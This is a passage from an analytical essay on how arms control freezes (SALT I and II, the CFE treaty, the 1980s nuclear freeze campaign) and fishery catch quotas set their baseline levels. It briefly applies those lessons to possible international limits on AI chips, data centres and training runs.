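The estimate of 740 included the G class, and the negotiators did not lower it when they excluded those submarines. By the CIA's numbers, the final text covered 638 to 682 launchers, so the baseline was 58 to 102 too high, or 9% to 16%. The Soviet Union could build that many launchers, enough for about four to six submarines, before it had to retire anything. American officials wanted Soviet retirements mainly to win Senate approval of the agreement, which may explain why they accepted a generous baseline as long as it led to the right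 ceiling.

The parties also did not define "under construction" in any of the attached statements. Smith's delegation had proposed on 3 May that the term cover submarines on building ways, in launch basins, being fitted out or on sea trials. The Soviet side had not accepted the wording by 25 May.

### What each side kept building

Kissinger suggested a freeze on new ICBM launchers to the Soviet ambassador on 9 January 1971, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, so both governments had more than 16 months to prepare for one. During the talks, the Soviet ICBM force grew from just over 1,000 launchers to about 1,500. Some of that growth may have been an attempt to get ahead of a freeze, but the Soviet Union had been expanding its force quickly before the talks began. Soviet submarine yards were also slowing down in the months before the count, which is evidence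 against such an attempt.

During the talks, the United States built no additional launchers and put MIRVs on the ones it had. According to the briefing notes, the agreement interrupted Soviet programmes and did "not affect the things we are doing". Nixon's officials also protected their next submarine, later called Trident. In a conversation published by the Office of the Historian, Kissinger told Nixon and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that he needed an arrangement that let the United States keep laying keels for it. In a message of 21 May, he asked for replacement rules that would allow this without destroying existing Polaris submarines. Starting the dismantling only when a replacement submarine began sea trials had that effect, because the first Trident submarine did not do so until 1981.

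The notes justify the agreement by projecting that without it, the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines with over 1,000 launchers in five years, compared with 62 and 950 under the agreement. That projection assumes Soviet shipyards would keep building eight or nine boats a year, although Odeen and Sonnenfeldt had already reported a slowdown. Still, the United States could not have launched a new class of submarine before about 1978, so it gave up very little by accepting even a loose ceiling on Soviet submarines.

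Warheads grew quickly on both sides. Installing Minuteman III, a missile with three warheads, in 550 of the 1,000 Minuteman silos raised that force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100. On submarines, 496 tubes received the Poseidon missile, which carried about ten warheads, for a total of nearly 5,000. The Pentagon's annual reports counted bombers' weapons as well:

| | 1972 | Around the start of 1979 | Change |
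|---|---|---|---|
| American ICBM and SLBM launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | none |
| Soviet ICBM and SLBM launchers, finished and under construction in 1972 | 2,358 | 2,348 | −10 |
| American strategic warheads | about 5,700 | about 9,200 | +61% |
| Soviet strategic warheads | about 2,500 | about 5,000 | +100% |

The launcher freeze held almost perfectly while the two countries' combined warhead count rose by about 70%. The agreement did not cause most of the American increase, since the United States had started its MIRV programme years earlier, but the two sides could agree much more easily on a unit that left that programme alone. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s wanted it to cover warheads too.

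The agreement also left out bombers. The Soviet Union wanted to count every American aircraft that could reach its territory with a nuclear weapon, including those based in Europe, but not its own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The two sides left out both the aircraft and the missiles. The United States had about 450 B-52 bombers, while the Soviet Union had about 190 heavy bombers. The United States planned to equip about 280 of its B-52s to carry up to 20 short-range missiles each. Fully loaded, they would carry 5,600 missiles, nearly as many weapons as the whole American strategic force had in 1972.

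### SALT II and the type rule

SALT II replaced the frozen levels with equal limits. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had agreed the outline at Vladivostok in 1974. Each side could have 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers in total, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs, according to a history republished by Aerospace Corporation (2021). The final treaty cut the overall limit to 2,250 by the end of 1981. It also limited each side to 1,200 missile launchers with MIRVs, of which 820 could be ICBM launchers. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments broadly observed it until 1986.

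To enforce a limit on MIRVs, each side had to know which of the other's launchers held them. The negotiators agreed to count launchers by type. *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (American Presidency Project) defines launchers with MIRVs as those "of the types developed and tested" for launching missiles with MIRVs. If one launcher of a type had ever contained or launched such a missile, every launcher of that type counted, except those used for tests and training. Satellites and radar could observe a test launch, so neither side had to inspect the other's silos.

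The hardest case for the rule was at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, where the Soviet Union had about 180 silos. Some held the SS-19, which had MIRVs, and others held single-warhead SS-11s, but the silos looked much alike from above. The Soviets wanted to count only the silos that held SS-19s. The Americans saw no way to check this or to stop the Soviets from later replacing SS-11s with SS-19s. The Soviet Union eventually gave in, and the treaty counts all the launchers in both areas as having MIRVs.

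This overcounted the Soviet force on the day of signature. It also gave the Soviet Union a reason to put MIRVs in the remaining silos, since each already counted against the allowance. A type rule tends to encourage a party to use the full capability of its equipment. The United States also had Minuteman II and III silos in the same missile wing, at Malmstrom in Montana, but the treaty's figure of 550 American ICBM launchers with MIRVs covers only Minuteman III.

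Types also let the negotiators limit warheads, which SALT I had not done, without counting them. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type, which meant up to ten for the Soviet SS-18 and six for the SS-19. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for the SS-18. If it filled the rest of its 820 permitted launchers with SS-19s, it could have 308 × 10 + 512 × 6 = 6,152 warheads on these missiles, so the limit was generous.

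The definition of a heavy missile changed too. SALT II defined a heavy ICBM as one heavier than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. The heaviest light ICBM was the SS-19, whose size the Americans had complained about under SALT I. Drafters who define a category by what exists on the reference date accept whatever the parties have built by then.

### The Backfire bomber

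The Soviet Union described its Backfire bomber as a medium-range aircraft. American officials calculated that it could reach the United States on a one-way flight or with refuelling, and many senators wanted to count it as a heavy bomber. In 1977 the Carter administration offered to postpone this dispute and the one over American cruise missiles, but the Soviet side refused.

In the end, the two sides left the Backfire out of the totals. In June 1979 Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft an intercontinental capability or increase its rate of production, and he confirmed that the rate was 30 a year. The treaty was to last until the end of 1985, so the Soviet Union could have built nearly 200 more by then. Parties can limit a production rate without agreeing on how many aircraft already exist, but the total keeps growing, and a party can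 gain by raising its output before the talks end.

### The agreed data base

With SALT II the Soviet Union for the first time gave official figures for its own strategic forces. The chief Soviet negotiator reportedly told the Americans that they had just repealed 400 years of Russian history. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the agreed numbers as of 1 November 1978:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
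|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of which with MIRVs | 550 | 576 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of which with MIRVs | 496 | 128 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total of launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 |

To meet the final limit of 2,250 launchers and bombers, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 and the United States 34. But the limit on launchers with MIRVs was 1,200, and the Soviet Union had 704 and the United States 1,046, so both could still add warheads.

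The table also allows a rough check of the American count from 1972. If the Soviet Union had traded in all 209 of its old ICBM launchers by 1978, the American figure of 1,618 would have fallen to 1,409. The Soviet figure was 1,398, less than 1% lower. Other changes in the force may have offset errors, but the agreement is far better than the Americans had managed with unfinished submarines.

The American bomber figure is well above the 450 or so B-52s in the 1972 notes because the treaty counted aircraft in storage, and the United States had many old B-52s parked in the Arizona desert. Counting stored weapons under a ceiling gives their owner a reason to destroy them. But the parties exempted 177 old American Atlas and Titan I missile silos, which were no longer operational and were partly dismantled.

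SALT II also counted unfinished weapons later in their construction than SALT I had. A submarine's launchers entered the total only when it began sea trials, and weapons assembled in a plant entered it when they left the plant. Each side had wanted its half-built submarines counted under SALT I because they raised its entitlement, but under SALT II's equal ceilings it preferred to leave them out for as long as possible. Satellites could also see the later stage more easily.

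### Tanks beyond the Urals

Eleven years later, equal ceilings gave the Soviet Union a reason to reduce its own count. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 countries signed on 19 November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other major weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each side had to destroy or convert what it held above the limit, starting from its holdings on the day of signature.

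During the talks, the Soviet Union moved huge amounts of equipment east of the Urals, beyond the area the treaty covered. The Los Angeles Times article *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed* (1990) reported that this included nearly 17,000 tanks. American officials had expected the Soviet Union and its allies to destroy about 100,000 weapons, and now expected half that. Nine days later, the Los Angeles Times reported that the transfers also reduced the number of inspections the Soviet Union had to accept, because its inspection quota depended on how many units and depots it had inside the area.

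A congressional committee, whose report appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, found that the Soviet military withdrew weapons beyond the Urals partly to avoid having to destroy them under the treaty. The committee also attributed the withdrawals to unilateral Soviet cuts and to agreements to leave Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, which meant moving troops and equipment elsewhere. The withdrawals did not break the treaty, because the Soviet declaration could correctly omit anything that was beyond the Urals on the day of the count.

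The dispute that nearly stopped the treaty was over equipment that had stayed in Europe. Soviet data showed that 6,289 items had gone to naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and the rocket forces, which the Soviet Union argued the treaty did not cover. The other signatories disagreed, and the United States and many others suspended ratification.

They settled both matters in June 1991 through statements outside the treaty. In the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Federation of American Scientists, 1991), Moscow limited what the disputed units could hold. Coastal defence and naval infantry, for example, could have no more than 933 tanks between them. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* (Federation of American Scientists) explains that these limits matched the units' holdings on the day the treaty was signed, and that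 neither side had to give up its reading of the text.

The Soviet representative promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured vehicles beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, 14,500 items in all. That is less than a third of the about 50,000 weapons that had escaped expected destruction through the transfers and other withdrawals. Russia missed the deadline and in mid-1996 agreed again to honour the pledge, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

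### Chips, data centres and training runs

Several of these rules could carry over to AI. SALT II's treatment of stored weapons suggests counting chips in warehouses, at least under a common ceiling. A type rule would count every chip of a kind that has trained large models as a training chip, which would help where inspectors cannot see what a chip is doing. Some chips used for other work would then count as training chips, much as some silos at Derazhnya counted as more than they were, and their owners would have less reason to keep them on that other work. For unfinished data centres, drafters could let companies complete whatever was under active construction at signature, provided the agreement first defined that stage, perhaps as a finished building with a working substation. Smith's preferred approach would avoid counting unfinished data centres, because any data centre begun after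 signature would have to replace an equal amount of older capacity. These rules fit training runs worst. Satellite images can show the building but not the run inside it, and a company can change the planned size of a run until it ends. To know how far a run had got on the reference date, drafters would need the company's own records or an evaluator already working there.

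## The nuclear freeze campaign and the dispute over existing levels

### The 1964 offer

On 21 January 1964, nearly six years before SALT opened, President Lyndon Johnson suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union explore "freezing the numbers and kinds" of their strategic nuclear vehicles, meaning long-range bombers and missiles and the missiles that might shoot them down. The United States was well ahead at the time, with several times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union.

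The Soviet government refused because the freeze would keep the Soviet Union strategically inferior, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter in a 1985 arms control study. American negotiators supplied more details in Geneva on 9 July. Later that month a British minister told Parliament there had been no progress because the Russians still would not accept the idea (Hansard, 1964). The two sides also disagreed about inspection. *Time* reported that Washington insisted on strict international control, while Communist delegates argued that Western inspectors would spy for NATO.

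The Soviet Union gained by refusing the 1964 freeze. It had about as many ICBM launchers as the United States when SALT opened, and the freeze it signed in 1972 let it keep over 500 more than the United States. The United States may also have missed a chance to keep MIRVs out of both arsenals. A 1964 freeze would have done this if negotiators had counted a missile with several warheads as a new kind, and by 1980 Soviet MIRVs were American planners' greatest worry.

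### Forsberg's Call

The freeze campaign of the 1980s began when the two forces were much closer in size. Randall Forsberg, a doctoral student at MIT who had worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, started drafting a proposal in December 1979. Peace groups had been considering a moratorium that the United States would adopt alone. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she told them the great majority of Americans would agree with them if the moratorium bound both countries. She said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

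She published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980 and set out more details in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, an article in Scientific American in November 1982. The National Academies' summary of the two gives these rules:

| Item | Rule under the freeze |
|---|---|
| Nuclear test explosions | Banned |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons | No further production |
| Nuclear warheads | No further production, but repairs allowed |
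| Missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads | No testing, production or deployment, except to replace worn-out missiles with the same type |
| Aircraft designed primarily to deliver nuclear weapons | No new types and no additional aircraft |
| Aircraft and cruise missiles that can carry either kind of weapon | Build them for conventional weapons only, or only as one-for-one replacements, or limit just their warheads |
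| Missile submarines | One-for-one replacement, carrying existing missiles |
| Non-nuclear air defences and anti-submarine weapons | Not covered |

Forsberg wanted a halt at existing levels first because she feared that reductions would come too late. The two countries had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons between them and planned to build about 20,000 more. Many of the new ones would be *counterforce* weapons, which are accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before launch. She argued that these would upset the balance and make war more likely in a crisis, because a government that expected to lose its missiles might fire them first. Since neither side was far ahead, she thought both could stop without losing anything and then negotiate deep cuts.

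Her ban on production closed a gap in SALT, which limited launchers but let each country build and store missiles. Supporters also thought a complete halt would be easier to check than a quota, because any new missile leaving a factory would break it. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) judged that satellites and similar means could monitor deployment and full missile tests, but that production would be harder to monitor. Supporters replied that a little cheating would not matter. Each side had 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so 100 secret ones would add half a percent at most.

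Repairs were harder to fit into a freeze. Factories would have to keep making spare parts. The Federation of American Scientists questioned a model freeze that closed final assembly plants but let other plants make and install missile components. A country could stockpile enough parts to assemble new missiles after a freeze ended, much as Chinese firms stockpiled memory and dies for AI chips. Hydrogen bombs also need tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so supporters of the freeze would have kept some reactors running under safeguards to replace it. They would have banned missile test flights. They expected both sides to gradually lose confidence in their missiles' accuracy as a result, and welcomed this because it would make a first strike less tempting.

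### The votes in Congress

On 10 March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield and Representatives Edward Markey and Silvio Conte introduced a freeze resolution in both houses. They wanted the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze on testing, production and further deployment, and then to negotiate major reductions. The sponsors set no reference date, so a missile that either side deployed during the talks could have become part of the existing level. However, they asked the negotiators to give special attention to weapons whose deployment would make a freeze harder to achieve.

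Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner answered with a resolution for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced levels", which President Reagan endorsed on 31 March. Lowenthal and Freedman trace the disagreement to the two camps' views of the nuclear balance. Kennedy and Hatfield's supporters thought the forces were roughly equal, while Jackson and Warner's thought the Soviet Union had advantages that had to be eliminated before a freeze began. Until then, both countries could continue their new weapons programmes, which critics said would make reductions harder.

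| Date | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee approves an immediate freeze | 28–8 |
| 5 August 1982 | House substitutes a freeze after reductions to equal levels | 204–202 |
| 5 August 1982 | House passes the resolution with the new text | 273–125 |
| 4 May 1983 | House passes a heavily amended freeze resolution | 278–149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate sets aside a freeze amendment by Kennedy | 58–40 |

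In the August vote, the House replaced the freeze text with one close to Jackson and Warner's. This is usually described as a two-vote defeat for the freeze. Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 590* lists William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, as the sponsor of the substitute. If one of the substitute's 204 supporters had switched sides, the vote would have been tied and the substitute would have failed.

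Voters were more favourable, passing freeze measures on 25 of the 28 state and local ballots where they appeared in November 1982. When the House returned to the subject in March 1983, opponents tried to let Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own reductions, but lost by 215 votes to 209, according to Papers Past's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*.

Opponents of the freeze did better with other amendments. The resolution that passed in May 1983 still put the freeze before reductions, but it tied the talks to maintaining "essential equivalence" between the two forces. It also left the United States free to modernise its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, and allowed one-for-one replacement by weapons of the same type (Voteview, 1983). A late amendment would end any freeze if reductions did not follow within a specified time, according to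 the Reuters report *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* (Papers Past). The resolution was not binding. In a statement, Reagan welcomed the late amendment but called the rest of the resolution so inconsistent that it was difficult to interpret (Reagan Library, 1983). He had a point, since members who disagreed about whether the forces were equal could all vote for "equivalence".

The campaign then asked Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. The National Academies found that this reduced the campaign's support. Some members had voted for both the general freeze resolution and the MX, a new American ICBM with ten warheads, and could not vote for both once the freeze applied to particular weapons.

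### Equal by which measure?

Reagan objected to the level of the proposed freeze. His administration said that freezing now would "codify existing Soviet military advantages", in a statement of May 1982 from the Reagan Library (1982). The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), from a conservative think tank, gave figures for the claim:

| Measure | United States | Soviet Union |
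|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and bombers | 1,948 | 3,222 |
| Missile throw-weight, in pounds | 3.3 million | 12.0 million |
| Equivalent megatons | 2,107 | 8,440 |
| Strategic warheads | about 9,000 | about 7,500 |

Throw-weight is the weight of warheads and related equipment that a missile can carry. Equivalent megatons measure destructive power against cities. *N* warheads of *Y* megatons each have *N* × *Y*^(2/3) equivalent megatons, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its yield.

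In January 1983 two Princeton researchers, Feiveson and von Hippel, in *The freeze and the counterforce race*, published the supporters' case with a count of warheads:

| Strategic warheads carried by | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 2,152 | 5,158 |
| Submarine missiles | 4,656 | 2,558 |
| Bombers | 2,570 | 313 |
| Total | 9,378 | 8,029 |

The two warhead totals are close, so the dispute was mostly about what to measure. Part of the Soviet lead in launchers comes from bombers. Heritage counted 835 Soviet bombers, including medium-range ones, although the Soviet Union had declared only 156 heavy bombers for SALT II. Counting only heavy bombers on both sides reduces the Soviet lead in launchers and bombers from about 1.65:1 to about 1.3:1.

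Heritage's figures for destructive power leave out part of American strength in the same way. Applying the formula to Feiveson and von Hippel's table gives about 2,130 equivalent megatons for American missiles alone, almost exactly Heritage's American total. Heritage therefore seems to have left out the bombers, which would add about 1,800. On Feiveson and von Hippel's figures, the Soviet lead is 2.8 to 1 without bombers and 1.6 to 1 with them. Heritage's ratio of 4 to 1 also depends on higher estimates of Soviet yields.

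Some of the Soviet lead was real by any count. The Soviet Union had well over twice as many ICBM warheads as the United States, and these were the fastest and most accurate weapons for attacking silos. Feiveson and von Hippel estimated that it had, or soon would have, about 4,000 accurate warheads for roughly 1,050 American silos, or nearly four per silo. The United States had about 2,100 for 1,400 Soviet silos, or one and a half per silo. Officials called this the "window of vulnerability". They worried that the surviving American submarines and bombers could not destroy hardened military targets, so a president could attack only Soviet cities.

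Supporters answered that three quarters of American warheads were not in silos, so a Soviet first strike would still meet a devastating reply. Soviet forces were more exposed because about two thirds of their warheads were on ICBMs. Feiveson and von Hippel counted over 10,000 planned American warheads that could each destroy a Soviet silo. One of the new missiles, the Pershing II, could reach the western Soviet Union from West Germany within ten minutes. Feiveson and von Hippel feared that Soviet leaders would respond by preparing to launch on warning of an attack, in which case a false alarm could start a war. President Carter had told Congress of a similar danger in 1980, while going ahead with some of the weapons.

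The administration had a better argument about timing. Heritage counted three new or significantly upgraded American strategic missiles since 1971 and at least 19 Soviet ones. The count is somewhat unfair because it lists four versions of the Soviet SS-18 separately. But Lowenthal and Freedman also thought the Soviet force had been modernised more recently and that American weapons would suffer more from ageing under a freeze. A freeze at any date in the early 1980s would have come just after the Soviet Union finished a round of new missiles and just before the United States began one. Critics added that Soviet air defences could keep improving while the B-52 bombers that had to get past them could not. The House responded in 1983 by including air defences, which would have made the freeze harder to negotiate and verify.

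Supporters of the freeze seem to have been right that the two sides' forces were comparable overall, and the administration was right that a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead in the weapons best suited to a first strike. Counting weapons could not show whether that lead was worth closing, because that depended on the consequences of closing it.

Reagan's proposal for equal levels also favoured the side that chose what to count. In the first phase of his Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, or START, each country would keep about 5,000 missile warheads, with no more than 2,500 on ICBMs. By Feiveson and von Hippel's figures, the Soviet Union would have had to remove more than 2,600 ICBM warheads, while the United States could have added nearly 350. The first phase left out bombers, and American bombers carried eight times as many warheads as Soviet ones.

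### Brezhnev's moratorium

In Europe, the Soviet Union offered a freeze while it was ahead. In 1976 it had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres. NATO decided in December 1979 to place 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and to negotiate in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service (1983) noted that Belgium and the Netherlands accepted the plan only with reservations about hosting missiles, so Moscow had reason to hope the allies might not carry it out.

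Leonid Brezhnev, in *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan*, had already proposed that both sides freeze medium-range missiles in Europe at "the existing level". On 16 March 1982 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop deploying them in its European territory without waiting for an agreement. The White House replied the same day that the offer was "neither unilateral, nor a moratorium" (Reagan Library, 1982). It argued that the Soviet Union already had 300 SS-20s with 900 warheads and could deploy more east of the Urals, where they could still reach Western Europe. Brezhnev had also made the halt conditional on NATO not preparing to deploy its own missiles.

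NATO had no comparable missiles in place, so a mutual freeze would have left it with none. The Press' *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy* (1982) quoted a complaint that Moscow wanted to "freeze the score for the rest of the game". In the same report, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London saw some propaganda in the offer, but thought Moscow might also be trying to speed up the Geneva talks because it was afraid they might fail.

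The American and Soviet governments disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had stopped deploying SS-20 missiles. A Soviet spokesman, Leonid Zamyatin, denied that any had gone into European territory since November 1981, according to Papers Past's *SS20 spread 'halted'*. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, had said that the Soviet Union was deploying one every five days. Both statements could have been true if the new missiles were going to Asia, where the Soviet Union later moved many of its tanks.

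Moscow measured the existing level differently because it counted British and French missiles. In December 1982 Brezhnev's successor, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s in Europe to 162, the number he attributed to Britain and France, if the United States deployed no new missiles there. Washington would not count its allies' missiles in a deal between the two superpowers. NATO kept to its 1979 plan, the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation left the talks.

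In May 1982 Brezhnev also proposed freezing strategic weapons as soon as START began, which turned out to be six weeks later. This was a good reference date because neither side could have deployed many extra weapons in that time. The White House rejected the proposal the same day because it objected to the existing level of weapons, which an early date did not address.

### Weapons as bargaining chips

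The administration's other objection was that a freeze would remove the Soviet Union's reason to accept reductions, because the United States would have nothing to offer in exchange for Soviet missiles if it stopped building. A weapon that a government funds partly in order to trade away is called a bargaining chip. According to Lowenthal and Freedman, critics told Congress that building such weapons wasted money or made reductions harder.

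Heritage cited two precedents. The Soviet Union had agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, when the United States had the more advanced system, and had agreed to talk about missiles in Europe only after NATO decided to deploy its own. But Steven Miller, in *The Freeze Debate Heats Up*, pointed out that Moscow might have other reasons to negotiate, such as the cost of its forces and the political benefits of an agreement. If so, stopping American programmes would have removed only one of its motives.

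The missiles in Europe fit the idea of a bargaining chip best. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment if the Soviet Union removed its existing missiles aimed at Western Europe (Congressional Research Service, 1982). He was asking Moscow to trade weapons it had for weapons NATO had only planned. Moscow declined, and in 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed another freeze at existing levels. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russian Easter Overture* criticised the proposal because it would leave the Soviet Union ahead by ten to one. In 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles to the Americans' 850. The American missiles probably helped bring about the agreement, but Gorbachev also wanted better relations and lower military spending, so the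 treaty does not show what the missiles achieved on their own.

The bargaining argument helped secure money for the MX, a missile that no treaty removed. The Air Force had wanted it since the early 1970s for military reasons. In March 1985 the administration brought its chief negotiator, Max Kampelman, home from Geneva to lobby the House, which then narrowly approved money for 21 more missiles. The United States deployed 50 and retired the last of them in 2005. In *The Danger of Thermonuclear War*, the Soviet dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov accepted that the West might have to spend billions on the MX to get Soviet land-based missiles reduced, but thought it should give up the MX if Moscow made real, verifiable cuts.

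A government may also come to value a bargaining chip too much to trade it. Kissinger supported long-range cruise missiles in 1973 partly as something to give up in SALT II, but the armed forces grew attached to them and resisted tight limits. A party that expects talks may therefore build weapons either to have more on the reference date or to have more to trade. Setting the reference date in the past prevents only the first kind of buildup.

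### Leaders and followers in AI

If the United States offered China a freeze on AI chips at present levels, it would repeat Johnson's offer with a lead of perhaps nine to one, and China would have the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union did in 1964. China might also hope to get better terms by catching up first, as the Soviet Union did. But the leader might refuse too. Although the United States had more warheads than the Soviet Union, the Reagan administration rejected a freeze because the country was behind on ICBMs and had new weapons nearly ready. An American lab with the best released model could likewise object if a rival had more chips, or if its own next model was a month from completion. The follower would prefer a common ceiling at the leader's level, but the leader would like that even less. Two parties are most likely to accept a freeze at present levels when both think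 they are about even and neither has a major project close to completion, but AI companies nearly always have one.

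## Quotas set from past catches and past production

Fisheries regulators have set entitlement baselines for hundreds of fish stocks since the late 1970s, while arms negotiators have set only a handful. The regulators often did so after years of public debate, which gave boat owners time to prepare.

### Why quotas follow catch history

In an open-access fishery, anyone with a boat may fish, and a fish belongs to whoever lands it. Each owner therefore gains from a faster boat, and together the boats can catch more than the stock replaces. Regulators usually begin by limiting the total catch and closing the season once boats have landed it. That can protect the fish, but it makes owners race harder to catch them before the season closes. Off Kodiak in Alaska, the halibut season lasted about 150 days in 1970. Pautzke and Oliver, who ran the staff of the council that manages federal fisheries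 off Alaska, report in *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* (1997) that by 1990 boats there had only three or four openings a year, each of a day or two. Crews went out in any weather, and most of the year's halibut reached processors at once.

An individual quota ends the race by giving each owner a share of the total catch, which they can take at any time in a longer season. Owners can usually sell or lease their shares. Regulators mostly hand out the shares for free according to catch history, meaning what each owner landed in certain past years. Records of those landings already exist, and quotas that match past catches let people who have borrowed to buy boats, whose support the regulator needs, carry on much as before.

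The shares can be worth far more than the fish they let an owner catch in a year. Alaskan quota sold for as much as $9 a pound when the fish brought around $1.50. The Alaskan formula averaged an owner's best five years, so an extra pound landed in one of those years could add as much as a fifth of a pound to the owner's annual quota from then on. At $9 a pound, that was worth $1.80, more than the fish. The actual gain was smaller because regulators scaled everyone's figure to fit the annual limit. Owners also couldn't know beforehand what quota would sell for. Still, catching fish at a loss could make sense if the catch counted toward quota.

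### New Zealand's appeals

New Zealand introduced quotas for 26 species or groups of species on 1 October 1986. For inshore fish, it based quotas on catches from 1982 to 1984, and each fisher chose the best two of the three years.

Letting people choose which years count inflates the total. Suppose one boat lands 100, 60 and 80 tonnes over three years, and another lands 60, 100 and 80. Together they catch 160 tonnes every year, but the average of each boat's best two years is 90, so their histories add up to 180. Connor, in *Initial Allocation of Individual Transferable Quota in New Zealand Fisheries*, found that for many species the total of the catch histories was appreciably higher than the catch in any of the years just before the quotas. Falling catches in some stocks and generous corrections to the record also contributed.

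*A new system*, in New Zealand's official encyclopedia Te Ara, says that fishers increased their activity once they knew quotas were coming and would depend on catch history. They had little time to do so. An advisory committee raised individual quotas as an option in August 1983, and the government published its proposal in September 1984, when four months remained of the three years that counted towards quotas. Connor's figures suggest the effect was small. Catches of the species that worried officials most were fairly stable from 1983 to 1986, except for school shark, whose catch had been climbing steeply since 1979.

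The larger problem came afterwards, when the government tried to buy back quota. The ministry told each fisher their provisional maximum, based on the catch record, and their guaranteed minimum, which was their share of the new, lower limit. If the new limit for a stock was 60% of all the provisional quotas, the minimum was 60% of the maximum. The government then offered to buy the difference. Fishers asked so much that NZ$100 million would have bought only 60% of the cuts. The government eventually paid NZ$42.5 million for 15,800 of the 21,500 tonnes it wanted to remove, and cut the other 5,700 without compensation. Some of the money paid for fish that nobody had been catching, because the provisional quotas were higher than the real catch.

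About 1,500 of the roughly 2,400 fishers who received a catch assessment asked for a review, mostly citing special circumstances such as illness or a broken-down boat. The reviews delayed the system by a year. After the final allocation, fishers filed about 1,100 appeals to a tribunal, many of which relied on a badly drafted clause. Under that clause, quotas were supposed to reflect a fisher's commitment when the minister declared the fishery to be under quotas. The declaration came in 1986, two years after the last catch that counted, so fishers who had expanded in the meantime could claim more.

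The tribunal awarded over 13,000 tonnes in the stocks covered by the buy-back, more than four fifths of what the government had just paid to remove. Many of those stocks ended up with limits above the original provisional total. The limit for snapper, the species that had caused most alarm, rose 22% in five years. Awards could raise the limits because New Zealand had defined quotas in tonnes, so a successful appeal did not reduce other fishers' quotas. In 1990 the government switched to percentages of the annual limit, mainly because it could not afford to buy back enough quota when the orange roughy catch had to fall. Under percentages, an extra award reduces the other owners' shares, which gives them a reason to oppose it.

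Some fishers had under-reported their catches in the qualifying years to avoid income tax. They admitted this in the reviews, when a larger past catch meant a larger quota. Officials also thought it reasonable to raise the proposed limits, since larger past catches implied larger stocks. A lab that had understated its chips or compute to stay below a reporting threshold would have the same reason to admit it once a larger figure meant a larger allowance.

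The allocation also depended on who counted as a commercial fisher. In 1983 the government had limited the term to people who earned at least NZ$10,000, or 80% of their income, from fishing, which excluded between 1,500 and 1,800 part-timers before anyone counted catches. The government had also consulted Maori representatives very little about the quotas, and in 1987 Maori claimants won court orders that stopped it from adding more species to the quota system. The 1992 settlement cost the government far more than the buy-back.

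### Control dates that slid

American regulators try to prevent a rush by announcing a control date, after which catches might not count towards any later quota. The announcement is only a warning, and regulators can still decide to count later catches.

Alaska's council set its first such date for halibut in November 1978, giving eight weeks' notice that catches after 31 December would earn no credit under any future limit on entry. It then dropped the plan containing the date. In March 1982 it voted for a moratorium that would admit only people who had fished by 1981, and a year later it changed the qualifying years to 1978–1982. The White House budget office blocked the moratorium in June 1983, while acknowledging that speculators had been entering the fishery since 1978 because of talk of limits. The government announced a cut-off date of 26 September 1985 for sablefish, a deep-water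 species. When the council chose quotas for both species in December 1991, it counted landings up to the end of 1990.

| Fishery | First cut-off date | Last year that counted | Quotas began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska halibut | 31 December 1978 | 1990 | 1995 |
| Alaska sablefish | 26 September 1985 | 1990 | 1995 |
| Pacific whiting, boats | 6 November 2003 | 2003 | 2011 |
| Pacific whiting, processors | 6 November 2003 | 2004 | 2011 |

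Pautzke and Oliver describe how the cut-off date for counting fishing history gets moved later. Closing a fishery without warning would work best, but federal law requires analysis and public consultation first. These alert the industry, and "effort pours in to establish a fishing history". Policymakers dislike retroactive dates and government lawyers doubt they are legal, so the cut-off usually becomes the day of the final decision.

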